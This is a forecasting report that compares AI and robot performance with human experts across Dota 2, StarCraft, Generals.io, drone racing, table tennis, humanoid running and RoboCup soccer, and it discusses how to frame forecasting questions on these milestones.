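OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. There are about 4.9 million ways to choose two teams of five from 17 heroes, compared with about 2 × 10^16 from all 117. OG therefore could not use most of the combinations that professionals normally prepare.

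The following week OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, but 3,140 of those wins were games that people abandoned. Without them, its record was 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams ever won, and since they had 42 wins between them, at least one beat the program more than once. A 99% win rate against the public is weak evidence of whether a professional team with a few weeks of practice could have found a reliable way to beat it.

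### Why neither laboratory went further

When Vinyals and colleagues introduced the StarCraft II tools in 2017, they planned to have programs play from the pixels on the screen. AlphaStar instead received a list of units with their exact positions and health. OpenAI Five received similar data and could take it all in at once, while a person has to click on different parts of the map.

Berner and colleagues wrote that they didn't train OpenAI Five on pixels because drawing every frame would have required many times more computing power, and because they wanted to study planning rather than vision. Those reasons are enough to explain the choice. OpenAI never tried and failed to train the system on images, so its success without them is not evidence of how hard that would have been.

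Difficulty probably played a larger part in why AlphaStar didn't overtake the best players. After 44 days of training on hundreds of chips, its ratings were below TLO's. But it was still improving, from the top 0.5% of players after 27 days to the top 0.15% at the end, so more training would probably have helped. DeepMind may have decided a higher rank was not worth the money. Choi wrote that superhuman performance in games is "not a goal in and of itself", and AlphaStar had already provided the research results DeepMind wanted.

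A forecaster has to allow for this by estimating two probabilities:

chance of the milestone = chance of a serious attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

A forecaster who thinks an attempt would have an 80% chance of success, but sees only a 25% chance that anyone will make one, should forecast 20%. If nobody tries before the deadline, the forecaster learns something about laboratories' priorities but very little about what AI can do.

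Early in 2019, Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues when a program that saw only the screen and acted at human speed would be clearly better than the best StarCraft players. The median answer among 20 usable responses was two years. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI produced such a program in that time, and the milestone in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which also required the program to play from video, was not met either. Korzekwa's respondents may have judged the technology correctly but overestimated how willing anyone would be to pay for such a program.

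### Generals.io on four GPUs

Generals.io is a much smaller game than StarCraft but shares some of its features. Players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the opponent's general, which starts hidden. Both players move at the same time, once every half second. The largest standard grid has 23 × 23 squares with nine options for each, so a player has at most 4,761 choices per turn.

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) presented a program that reached the top 25 of the game's public rankings. It first imitated expert players, then trained against several other programs and earned extra rewards for gaining land and armies. A year later, Straka and colleagues dropped all three methods, and their new program started from random play.

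A program that plays at random hardly ever captures a distant general, so it has few wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart. They gradually increased the distance to between 17 and 28 squares as the program got better at beating a random opponent.

They made two other changes that needed little computing. They trained the program only on the quarter of its moves whose results differed most from its predictions, which roughly halved the time for each round of training. For games against people, they used a running average of the network's settings instead of the latest ones. This kept some of what the program had learned against earlier versions of itself, much as AlphaStar's league did, and raised its rating by an average of 65 Elo points after the early rounds.

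| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | Generals.io program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 971,000 | None | None |
| Training opponents | League of almost 900 saved versions | Latest version 80%, older versions 20% | Current version only |
| Rewards | Winning, plus bonuses for human strategies | Winning, plus intermediate successes | Winning only |
| Hardware | 32 AI chips for each of 12 programs | Up to 1,536 GPUs for training the network, plus other machines | 4 GPUs |
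| Training time | 44 days | 180 days over ten months | 7 days |

The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play in 2026, when 14,616 people and programs played ranked games. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and its record against the two strongest people was 189–67 and 32–18. The best human still won about a quarter of their games against it, and nobody has reported training an adversary to beat it.

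The program also learned to guess where the unseen enemy general was. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network usually focused on the general's likely area. After the players' armies had met but before the general was visible, that part picked the right 3 × 3 block of squares on 32% of turns, compared with under 2% for random guessing. Ataraxos needed a separate network to guess hidden information in Stratego.

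AlphaStar's league and human data may still have been necessary. Without human games, a StarCraft program has to discover long sequences of building and research before any of them help it win, and moving the players' bases closer together would not remove that problem. But AlphaStar used about 600 times as many chip-days as the Generals.io program, on older chips, so a forecaster should not assume that the next real-time game will need a project of AlphaStar's size, especially if someone can write a fast simulator for it.

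### Grok 5 and the League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk said he wanted Grok 5, an AI model from his company xAI, to play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported that Grok would watch the game through a camera, with its reaction time and click rate limited to those of an average person. It would have to learn the game by reading about it and experimenting.

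The South Korean team T1, who had just won the 2025 world championship, replied that they were ready. Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, answered "Let's Discuss", according to Sheep Esports. In December T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he expected his team to win (Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk’s Grok 5 AI*, 2025). International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* described the match as "scheduled for 2026" but gave no exact date.

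By 5 December 2026 there was still no public report of a match or a date for one. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that xAI expected to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, which would have left most of the year to prepare.

Musk's conditions are much stricter than those OpenAI Five faced. Grok would have to recognise everything from an image, and it would be limited to an average person's reaction speed against professionals who react much faster. Vision is probably no longer the main obstacle, because today's models handle images far better than those of 2019. Grok would also have to decide quickly, and large general models usually take longer to respond than OpenAI Five, which made 7.5 decisions a second with a fairly small network.

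With 26 days left in 2026, Grok's chance of winning such a match this year depends mostly on whether anyone can arrange one. If a forecaster gives the match a 2% chance of happening and Grok a 50% chance of winning it, the forecast is 1%. Even 1% seems too high, because the players, the publisher and xAI would all have to agree on terms within weeks.

A match against T1 might not settle the question either. T1 lost to the Chinese team BLG at the 2026 world championship in November (GameK's *Biểu cảm của Faker chiếm trọn spotlight sau trận thua của T1*, 2026), so people could dispute whether T1 is still "the best human team". Musk also left open whether one copy of Grok would control all five characters or five copies would play as separate teammates.

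A more useful question would be "If Grok plays the reigning world champions under Musk's camera and speed limits before 1 January 2028, will it win the match?" The organisers would cancel the question if no match took place, so forecasters could concentrate on how well Grok plays. A separate question could cover whether the match will happen.

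## Running, racing and table tennis against robots

In 2026 humanoid robots ran faster than the human world records at several distances, and Sony's robot Ace beat most of the professional table tennis players it faced. Autonomous drones have raced human champions since 2022, with mixed results. All these machines faced problems that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five avoided by receiving exact data straight from the game.

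### What a physical body adds

A robot estimates where things are from its sensors, and those estimates contain errors. In table tennis, the ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second and spin at more than 160 revolutions per second, according to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*. A small error in estimating the spin can send the robot's return off the table.

The robot also has a delay between seeing and acting, which Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 cm during Ace's delay and 4.6 m during an elite player's. The table is only 2.74 m long, so people have to anticipate the fastest shots.

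Motors limit how quickly a robot can move, but stronger motors and bigger batteries add weight. Parts also shift or break. Crashes often left one racing drone's camera pointing in a slightly different direction, so its team had to fly a slow lap to recalibrate it.

Practice on a physical robot is also slow. The Stratego program Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. If a table tennis rally takes ten seconds, one robot would need about 50 years of continuous play to complete that many rallies.

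### Training in simulation

Most teams get round the shortage of practice with sim-to-real transfer, which means training a robot's controller in simulation and running it on the physical robot. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they did this for a drone called Swift:

1. They built a simulator from equations for the drone's propellers, motors and air resistance.
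2. They trained a neural network in the simulator, rewarding it for approaching the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view.
3. They flew the real drone around the track while an external system measured its exact position.
4. They compared these measurements with the drone's own estimates and with the simulator's predictions, and built statistical models of both kinds of error.
5. They added the errors to the simulator and trained the network further.
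6. They raced the drone using only its onboard sensors and computer.

This method requires precise measurements at the track. The organisers of a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi did not allow them, so a team from Delft University of Technology relied on randomised simulation instead. Each simulated drone behaves slightly differently, because the computer draws its physical properties at random:

simulated value = measured value × (1 + u), where u is between −r and r.

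In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) mostly used an r of 30% to 50%. For one controller, they varied the motors' top speed by up to 40% around 3,100 radians per second, so top speeds in simulation ranged from 1,860 to 4,340. A controller that can fly all the simulated drones will probably cope with the real one, whose exact properties nobody knows. On its fastest lap, the real drone sometimes differed from the measured values by more than 30% and still finished.

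The simulator predicted the real drone's lap times well but its crash rate poorly, because it did not accurately model the errors in the drone's vision. Forecasters should therefore trust a laboratory's simulated speeds more than its simulated reliability.

### Drones and cars

The drone Swift raced three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. That record alone is weak evidence that it was better, since an evenly matched drone would win at least 15 about 21% of the time. But its best race was half a second faster than any human's, and only two of its ten losses came from being slower. In the other eight, it hit a gate or its opponent.

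In April 2025 the Delft drone, using a single camera, beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It completed two laps in 17.18 seconds in the first round and 16.59 in the second. Two of the human pilots took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds when they raced each other. In the final, neither the drone nor its human opponent recorded a finishing time.

A human won the next championship, held on 21–22 January 2026 (DroneLife, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*, 2026). Minchan Kim of South Korea beat an autonomous drone from a different team, TII Racing, by five heats to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Kim often let the autonomous drone lead and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, it clipped a gate and could not recover, although human pilots sometimes can.

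One narrow defeat doesn't prove that people are still better, since a drone with a 60% chance of winning each heat would lose a best-of-nine final about 27% of the time. Slowing down to avoid crashes can leave a drone too slow to win. The Delft team's most reliable controller completed 88% of its 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, which wouldn't beat a good human pilot who finishes.

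Progress in drone racing sped up when more money became available. At an annual academic competition, the top speed rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. Later that year, the top speed was 9.2 in a series with standard drones and a million-dollar prize. Swift reached about 22 in 2022, and the Delft drone reached almost 28 in 2025.

Car racing is further behind. Sony AI's GT Sophy reached superhuman level in the driving game Gran Turismo in 2022. With real cars, a team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, where driverless cars race each other. In TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, Johannes Betz, one of the professors involved, still called human-like driving the biggest challenge. A win over other driverless cars gives little indication of when a driverless car will beat the best human drivers.

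### How Ace reached professional level

In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had at least ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week. It lost both its matches against professionals, winning one game, according to Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026). Ace first beat a professional in December 2025, according to Sony AI. Between February and April 2026 it beat seven more, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals.

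Ace is a robotic arm with eight joints. Nine ordinary cameras around the court track the ball 200 times a second. Three other sensors, which register only changes in brightness, measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second.

Sony AI trained Ace by reinforcement learning in simulation, starting from situations recorded in human play. One neural network, the policy, chooses the arm's movements using only the imperfect measurements that would be available in a real match. Another, the critic, receives perfect information from the simulator and uses it to evaluate how well the policy is doing. These more accurate evaluations help the policy learn to anticipate the ball, and the robot doesn't need the critic in a match. The policy needed no further training after the move to the real arm, although Peter Dürr, the lead engineer, had doubted that this approach would work on a physical robot.

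The simulation overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, which the team discovered only when Ace played stronger opponents who smashed harder. Data from those matches improved the simulator, which in turn improved the robot, so progress depended partly on finding strong people to play against.

Sony AI made many changes between the two rounds:

| | April 2025 | February to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
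| Control during rallies | Several networks, to vary the play | One network with nine combinations of aim and spin |
| Size of the policy | Roughly 2 million weights | 4.5 million weights |
| Size of the critic | Roughly 6 million weights | 51.5 million weights |
| Training shots | Earlier human play | Added shots from matches with stronger players |
| Serves | Developed with one way of tossing the ball | Developed with many tosses, and from both sides of the table |
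| Time to detect the ball | About 10 milliseconds | 8.5 milliseconds |
| Arm | Original version | Over 4 kg lighter, with stronger motors |

The engineers also improved the simulated physics and added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive. Because they made so many changes at once, it is hard to tell which helped most.

### How strong is Ace?

The results against professionals were less even than the total of seven suggests. Men and women have separate world rankings.

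| Opponent | Sex | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | F | 195 | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | F | 32 | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono | M | 296 | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi | F | 32 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano | M | 179 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Kihara | F | 13 | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | M | 99 | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
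| Igarashi | M | 211 | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | F | 5 | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

Three of the seven professionals lost to Ace only in internal sessions without external umpires. With umpires present, Ace won every match against the two women but no more than half of its matches against either man. It never beat Ono, although he had the lowest career-best ranking of the eight.

The matches were also short, at best of three games. A player who wins 40% of games would win 35% of best-of-three matches, compared with 29% of best-of-seven matches, the format for singles at the 2024 Olympics.

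All eight opponents were playing Ace for the first time. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's emotions and expectations but couldn't with a robot. People might do better after studying Ace, as they did with the Go program KataGo. The only evidence on this comes from Shiomi, who won a quarter of her matches in February and none three weeks later, though Ace may have improved in the meantime.

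Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements partly support her, since Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but can't match their highest spin. But her estimate is one player's impression after a single session.

### The Beijing half marathon

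The robot Tiangong Ultra won Beijing's first humanoid half marathon in April 2025 in 2:40:42. A forecaster who expected the winning time to fall by 30% a year would have predicted that robots would beat the human record in 2028. Honor's robot Flash finished in 50:26 in April 2026, beating Jacob Kiplimo's human record of 57:20.

The first half-marathon result was a poor basis for forecasting because so few teams had tried. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reported that the number of teams grew from 20 to more than 100 in a year. The new entrants included Honor, a large company with its own engineers and suppliers.

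Flash was not the first robot across the line. A remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, finished in 48:19, according to AP's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). But the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, to encourage teams to develop robots that steer themselves. The adjusted time was

48:19 × 1.2 ≈ 57:59,

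which put it behind Flash. It would have had to finish in under 42:02 to win. About 40% of the robots steered themselves.

The race also differed from a human one in that robots started 30 seconds apart and judges recorded battery changes along the way, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). A question writer should specify whether a robot may change its battery.

Flash's time also gives a rough idea of how robots would do over 5 km, a distance that AI Impacts included in its 2016 survey. Its time was 3,026 seconds, so its average pace was

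3,026 × 5 / 21.0975 ≈ 717 seconds, or about 11:57 per 5 km.

Kiplimo averaged about 13:35 per 5 km. Joshua Cheptegei ran 12:35.36 when he broke the 5,000 m track record in 2020. Flash's average 5 km time was 38 seconds faster than Cheptegei's record, over a distance four times as long. A strict judge might still require an actual 5 km race.

### Records on the track

Robots improved just as quickly at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2025 and 2026. The times below come from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) and its earlier report *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing*. The 2025 time for 400 m comes from Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026).

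| Distance | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.5 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 88 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |

The best robots averaged about 10.5 metres per second over 400 m and 10.6 over 1,500 m, compared with 9.3 and 7.3 for the human record holders. Robots don't tire as people do, so their advantage should grow with distance until their batteries run low or their motors overheat.

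This helps with forecasts for the next half marathon, which is set for 18 April 2027, according to the Beijing government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration*. Another threefold improvement is very unlikely, because the robot would have to finish in about 16 minutes, averaging roughly 80 km/h. A robot that kept up the 1,500 m pace for the whole distance would finish in about 33 minutes. The course has slopes, bends and narrow sections, so the winning time will probably be between 33 and 50 minutes.

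### Is the robot's body fair?

Some of the robots' speed came from bodies built to do little except run. Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 cm, to 1.05 m, before the Games. Scott Walter, an analyst at a robotics investment fund, called the winning robots "barely humanoid" and told Live Science that they had no hands or wrists and fewer joints in their hips and ankles, which made them lighter. After the 100 m final, the winner and several others crashed into a padded barrier, and staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers (AP, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again*, 2026).

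Whether robots have beaten Usain Bolt's 100 m record also depends on the size of robot the rules allow. The fastest robot in the class for small robots took 11.98 seconds, much slower than Bolt. The event can also differ between robots and people. A robot cleared 2.88 m in the high jump, compared with the human record of 2.45 m, but it jumped from a standing start, while people take a run-up.

Sony AI tried to keep the speed and reach of its table tennis robot, Ace, close to a skilled player's. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, said it would be easy to build a machine that sucks in the ball and shoots it back too fast for anyone to return. But John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, said Ace's all-seeing cameras leave a human with two eyes little chance (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*).

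Both have a point. Ace's arm gives it no obvious advantage in power, and professionals still produce more spin. Its cameras do give it an advantage, because they view the ball from all around the court. A stricter milestone would require all the sensors to be on the robot, as they were on the drones in the Abu Dhabi races. Ace would then have to play from a moving viewpoint, and its results so far are weak evidence of how well it would do.

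### Which sports could come next

Longer running races are the easiest to predict. At Flash's pace, a marathon would take about 1 hour 41 minutes, while the fastest people take around two hours. The main uncertainty is whether anyone will organise suitable races. Once someone does, robots will probably beat the best human times at 5,000 m, 10,000 m and the marathon, provided that teams can change batteries.

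AI should master drone racing soon. Autonomous drones already fly faster than champions, and teams can train them in simulation to avoid other drones and recover from some collisions. Autonomous drones will probably win a best-of-nine final within the next two championships, but a forecasting question about whether they "consistently" beat humans should require several such wins.

A table tennis win over one of the ten best men will probably take longer. Within a year, Ace went from losing to professionals to beating most of those it played, and its developers know that it needs more spin. But the top men are much stronger than anyone it has played, and they would have time to study it. If Sony AI continues the project, Ace seems more likely than not to win a best-of-three match against one of them by the end of 2028. Winning a best-of-seven match against a man who has practised against Ace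 would be much harder.

Tennis and badminton combine these difficulties. A robot would need to read the ball or shuttlecock as well as Ace does while covering a much larger court. If the rules allowed wheels or rails, the robot would not have to run and swing at the same time, and the milestone could come years earlier.

Walter suggested the decathlon as the next target and said he wouldn't be surprised by an attempt in 2027. Robots have already beaten the human records in three of its ten events: the 100 m, 400 m and 1,500 m. Running events score

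points = A × (B − time in seconds)^C,

where A, B and C are fixed for each event. For the 100 m, a time of 8.64 seconds gives 25.4347 × (18 − 8.64)^1.81, or about 1,456 points. The robots' three times together are worth about 4,700. Kevin Mayer's world-record score in 2018 was 9,126, so a robot would need an average of only about 630 points from each of the other seven events.

If a team may bring a different robot for each decathlon event, that could happen within a few years. A single robot competing in all ten would need hands for the throws and the pole vault, and the weight of the hands would slow it on the track. It would also have to finish the 100 m in good enough condition to compete in the long jump.

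## Robot soccer and the 2050 goal

RoboCup's founders set out to build a team of humanoid robots that could beat the human world champions at soccer by 2050. In July 2026 two RoboCup teams played the first eleven-a-side game between humanoids. The players were about 95 cm tall, and the field was about one twenty-fourth the area of a full-size pitch.

*Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) traces the project to June 1993, when Minoru Asada, Hiroaki Kitano and other Japanese researchers planned a "Robot J-League". So many researchers abroad wanted to join that it became the Robot World Cup, or RoboCup. The first tournament took place in Nagoya in 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

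RoboCup's founders considered chess too abstract. According to the RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), they wanted to combine AI software and robots in an unpredictable environment. A soccer robot has to find the ball with its own cameras, stay on its feet and work with teammates while opponents try to stop it, whereas a chess program receives the exact position and can calculate while nothing moves.

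The official goal, according to the BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?*, is for fully autonomous humanoids to beat the winner of the most recent World Cup under FIFA's rules. This leaves some details open. There should be a World Cup in 2050, so the opponent could be the 2046 or 2050 champion, depending on the month of the match. FIFA's rules don't limit a robot's size, strength or sensors. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022) accepts that the rules will need limits on size at least.

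### Teamwork in simulation

RoboCup has included simulated soccer from the start, which let researchers study teamwork long before robots could walk reliably. More than 20 years ago, programmers wrote formations and position-swapping rules for teams of eleven simulated players.

Learned teamwork came later, in 2022, when DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to play two-a-side. They first imitated human movements, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played matches, in which they began to coordinate instead of just chasing the ball. In 2024 DeepMind put learned soccer on real robots, but only miniature ones playing one against one, so it could not test passing. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (Syarubany, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes that system as a single network that learned to walk, turn, kick, get up and switch between these skills.

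In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI announced that its S1 model had learned soccer through self-play in simulation, with scoring as its only objective. According to the company's account in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* (Takahashi, 2026), S1 learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get back up, and games with four players showed early signs of passing. The company chose which results to present, so a match against an outside team would be much better evidence.

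### From three-a-side to eleven-a-side

In June 2025 four Chinese university teams played three-a-side soccer in Beijing with identical T1 robots from Booster Robotics. Tsinghua University beat China Agricultural University 5–3 in the final. Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament* reported that the organisers allowed some collisions because the robots had trouble avoiding moving obstacles. Cheng Hao, who founded Booster and sells its robots, compared the standard of play to that of five- and six-year-old children, but nobody had tested the comparison in a match.

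RoboCup merged its two humanoid leagues into one for 2026, with three divisions by size. UT Austin (2026) reports that the division for the largest robots grew from four teams to 22 in a year, as many teams adopted the T1. This division allows robots up to 1.9 m tall, but the T1 is about 1.2 m tall and weighs 30 kg, according to *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025). Tsinghua won the division with the T1.

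The standard of play varied widely. The Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026) lists 44 games in the opening rounds of the Large Division. In 28 of them, at least one team failed to score. Fourteen were won by five or more goals, and six finished 0–0. UT Austin's team came fourth, but its robots had trouble finding the ball on a field bigger than their one at home. They also tried to pass free kicks to teammates that weren't on the field, and took so long to line up shots that defenders could block them.

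The eleven-a-side game took place on 5 July, after the official competition. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. DFKI, a German research centre that helps run B-Human, credits the team's passing in *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) and says the match lasted one half. Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026) gives its length as 45 minutes, although official games that week typically lasted 20 minutes in total.

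The RoboCup Federation described the teams as "full-sized", which is true of the number of players but not of the robots. The field was also small for them. Shrinking a 105 × 70 m pitch in proportion to a player's height, from 180 cm to 95 cm, gives an area of about

105 × 70 × (95/180)² ≈ 2,050 square metres.

The robots played on a field of 308 square metres, less than a sixth of that. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) called the robots "small, wobbly players".

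The score is a poor measure of how well either team handled eleven players, because B-Human had already beaten the same opponents 8–1 and 6–0 that week with five or fewer. The match is more useful as evidence that 22 robots could play an organised game at all.

### How B-Human coordinates eleven robots

B-Human's robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning, but people designed their teamwork. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026), in *B-Human '26*, explain how it works:

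1. Each robot votes for a formation by wireless message, and the team adopts the most popular one.
2. Each robot works out which player should take which position.
3. The robot that can get behind the ball soonest goes to play it. It keeps its place in the formation, so the others stay spread out and available for passes.
4. The robot with the ball compares a shot with a pass to each teammate.

In the second step, the robots try to make the longest run as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. Suppose robots A and B stand at 0 m and 4 m along a line, and the positions to fill are at 4 m and 8 m. If B stays put, A runs 8 m. If A goes to 4 m and B goes to 8 m, each runs 4 m. The total distance is the same, but the second plan takes half as long.

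Ten outfield players can fill ten positions in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Checking them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, but the robots update their decisions every 17 milliseconds. B-Human therefore borrowed a method from simulated soccer. The method ranks all the distances and replaces each with a power of two as a penalty, so that one long run outweighs all the shorter ones combined. In the example, distances of 0, 4, 4 and 8 m become penalties of 1, 2, 2 and 8. The first plan totals 1 + 8 = 9 and the second 2 + 2 = 4. A standard algorithm can find the lowest total about 7,000 times faster than checking every possibility.

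For the fourth step, the value of a pass is

chance that the pass succeeds × chance that the teammate then scores.

If these are 70% and 40%, the pass is worth 28%, so the robot would pass unless its own shot had a better chance.

None of this needed a breakthrough in AI. The team had worked with its new robots for less than six months, and most of the method came from older leagues. Once robots could walk and kick well enough, adding players was fairly easy.

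### How far robots are from professionals

Most of the robot figures below come from Hasselbring and colleagues. The kicking figures come from Syarubany and colleagues and are for RoboNaldo, another laboratory's system. The figures for professionals are approximate.

| Part of the game | Robots in 2026 | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Up to 2 m/s in matches | Sprints of 9–10 m/s |
| Kicking | Ball speed up to 13.1 m/s, average miss of 0.73 m from 3 m away | Hard shots of about 30 m/s |
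| Balance under contact | Often fall, but can get up by themselves | Stay upright through most challenges |
| Vision | Usually know their own position to within 10 cm, but can't track a ball in the air | Judge high passes while running |
| Passing | Along the ground on a 22 m field | 40 m or more through the air |
| Team decisions | Formations and rules that people wrote | Adapt to opponents during the match |
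| Stamina | Games of 20 to 30 minutes | 90 minutes, often covering over 10 km |
| Safety around people | Emergency stop in practice matches | Routine physical contact |

Speed is probably the easiest gap to close, since other humanoids already run faster than people on a track. But those robots are built mainly for running. A soccer robot also has to stop, turn and kick, and take a shoulder charge without falling over.

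A miss of 0.73 m from 3 m away would grow to about 2.7 m from the penalty spot, more than a third of the goal's width. Power is also a problem. Ignoring air resistance, a ball kicked at speed v can fly at most v²/9.81 metres before it lands. At 13.1 m/s that is 17.5 m, and a 40 m pass would need about 20 m/s.

Robots also can't yet kick both powerfully and in many different ways. Syarubany and colleagues taught one robot seven kicks, including sideways and backward ones. In simulation, it sent the ball within half a metre of the target only 15% of the time, with an average top ball speed of 2.9 m/s. RoboNaldo did better on both measures, but it kicks only forwards and mostly with its right foot. It also depends on a scripted recovery after each kick. Without that recovery, the robot stayed upright in only 24% of attempts, down from 99%.

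Robots are learning some individual soccer skills earlier than planned. In August 2026, Tageblatt's *Studie* (2026) reported that a robot trained in simulation could follow a moving ball, shoot from different directions and score against a human goalkeeper. RoboCup researchers had set that challenge for 2030.

Making the robots safe may take longer. A robot that can beat professionals must run and kick as hard as they do, and people would have to agree to collide with it. The Next Web notes that hard-kicking robots have already hurt bystanders at other events. According to the 2022 roadmap, robots with stiff joints could not safely share a pitch with people, so engineers may need softer bodies and motors that give way on impact.

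### What happened to the roadmaps

RoboCup's researchers have published two kinds of plan. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014) sets targets every five years:

| Year | Smallest robot | Field length | Players | Each half | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 minutes | None |
| 2025 | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 minutes | None |
| 2030 | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 minutes | Amateurs |
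| 2035 | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 minutes | Junior champions |
| 2040 | 140 cm | 90–120 m | 11 | 45 minutes | All games against people |

By 2026 the league was behind on most of these. Its longest field was 22 m, and games in the two divisions for bigger robots had at most five players a side. Even the 30-minute games at Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games were shorter than those planned for 2020. The eleven-a-side demonstration came 14 years ahead of the date for eleven players, but it used smaller robots on a much smaller field, so judging by the number of players alone would overstate RoboCup's progress.

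The 2022 roadmap replaced dates with conditions because its authors found that progress depended on breakthroughs, which don't keep to a timetable. A field should grow once robots from at least three teams can cross it in 20 seconds and kick the ball half its length. For a field of length L metres, that means

speed > L/20 metres per second, and kick > L/2 metres.

| Current field length | Speed needed | Kick needed | Next field |
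|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 1.05 m/s | 10.5 m | 32 × 21 m |
| 32 m | 1.6 m/s | 16 m | 43 × 32 m |
| 43 m | 2.15 m/s | 21.5 m | 65 × 43 m |
| 65 m | 3.25 m/s | 32.5 m | 105 × 70 m |

B-Human's robots are fast enough for the first two steps and nearly fast enough for the third. But each change of field requires about two years' notice, so four changes in a row would take until about 2034. Few teams have room for a full-size pitch or money for eleven robots, so space and money may hold the league back more than walking speed does. The merged league plans to write a new roadmap, according to Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level*, and could skip some steps.

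The same document suggests introducing offside once robots can locate themselves and their opponents to within a fiftieth of the field's length, or 44 cm on a 22 m field. B-Human's robots seem to locate themselves accurately enough, though the team judged this informally from match videos. They track only opponents they have detected recently and don't share those opponents' positions with teammates.

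### No common rating with human teams

Chess programs played people with Elo ratings long before they could beat the world champion, so their progress was easy to plot. Robot soccer teams play only each other. B-Human scored 73 goals and conceded three in eight official games at RoboCup 2026, which shows that it is much stronger than its rivals but not how it would do against a school team.

The quickest way to get a common scale would be to have robots play children. Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2* describes a future with two classes of robot, one for playing with children up to ten and the other for teenagers and adults. If RoboCup held a yearly match against several age groups, forecasters could plot the oldest group the robots beat. Handicap matches, such as five robots against three adults, would also help. In Go, progress in handicap stones gave a much better forecast of AlphaGo's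 win than progress in Elo ratings.

Until then, forecasters have to rely on separate measurements such as speed, which can mislead. Cheng put robots' top speed at 1 m/s in June 2025, and B-Human reported 2 m/s in 2026. If speed kept doubling every year, robots would match professional sprinters by about 2029, but that projection is based on only two measurements, from different robots and developers.

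### What RoboCup researchers expect

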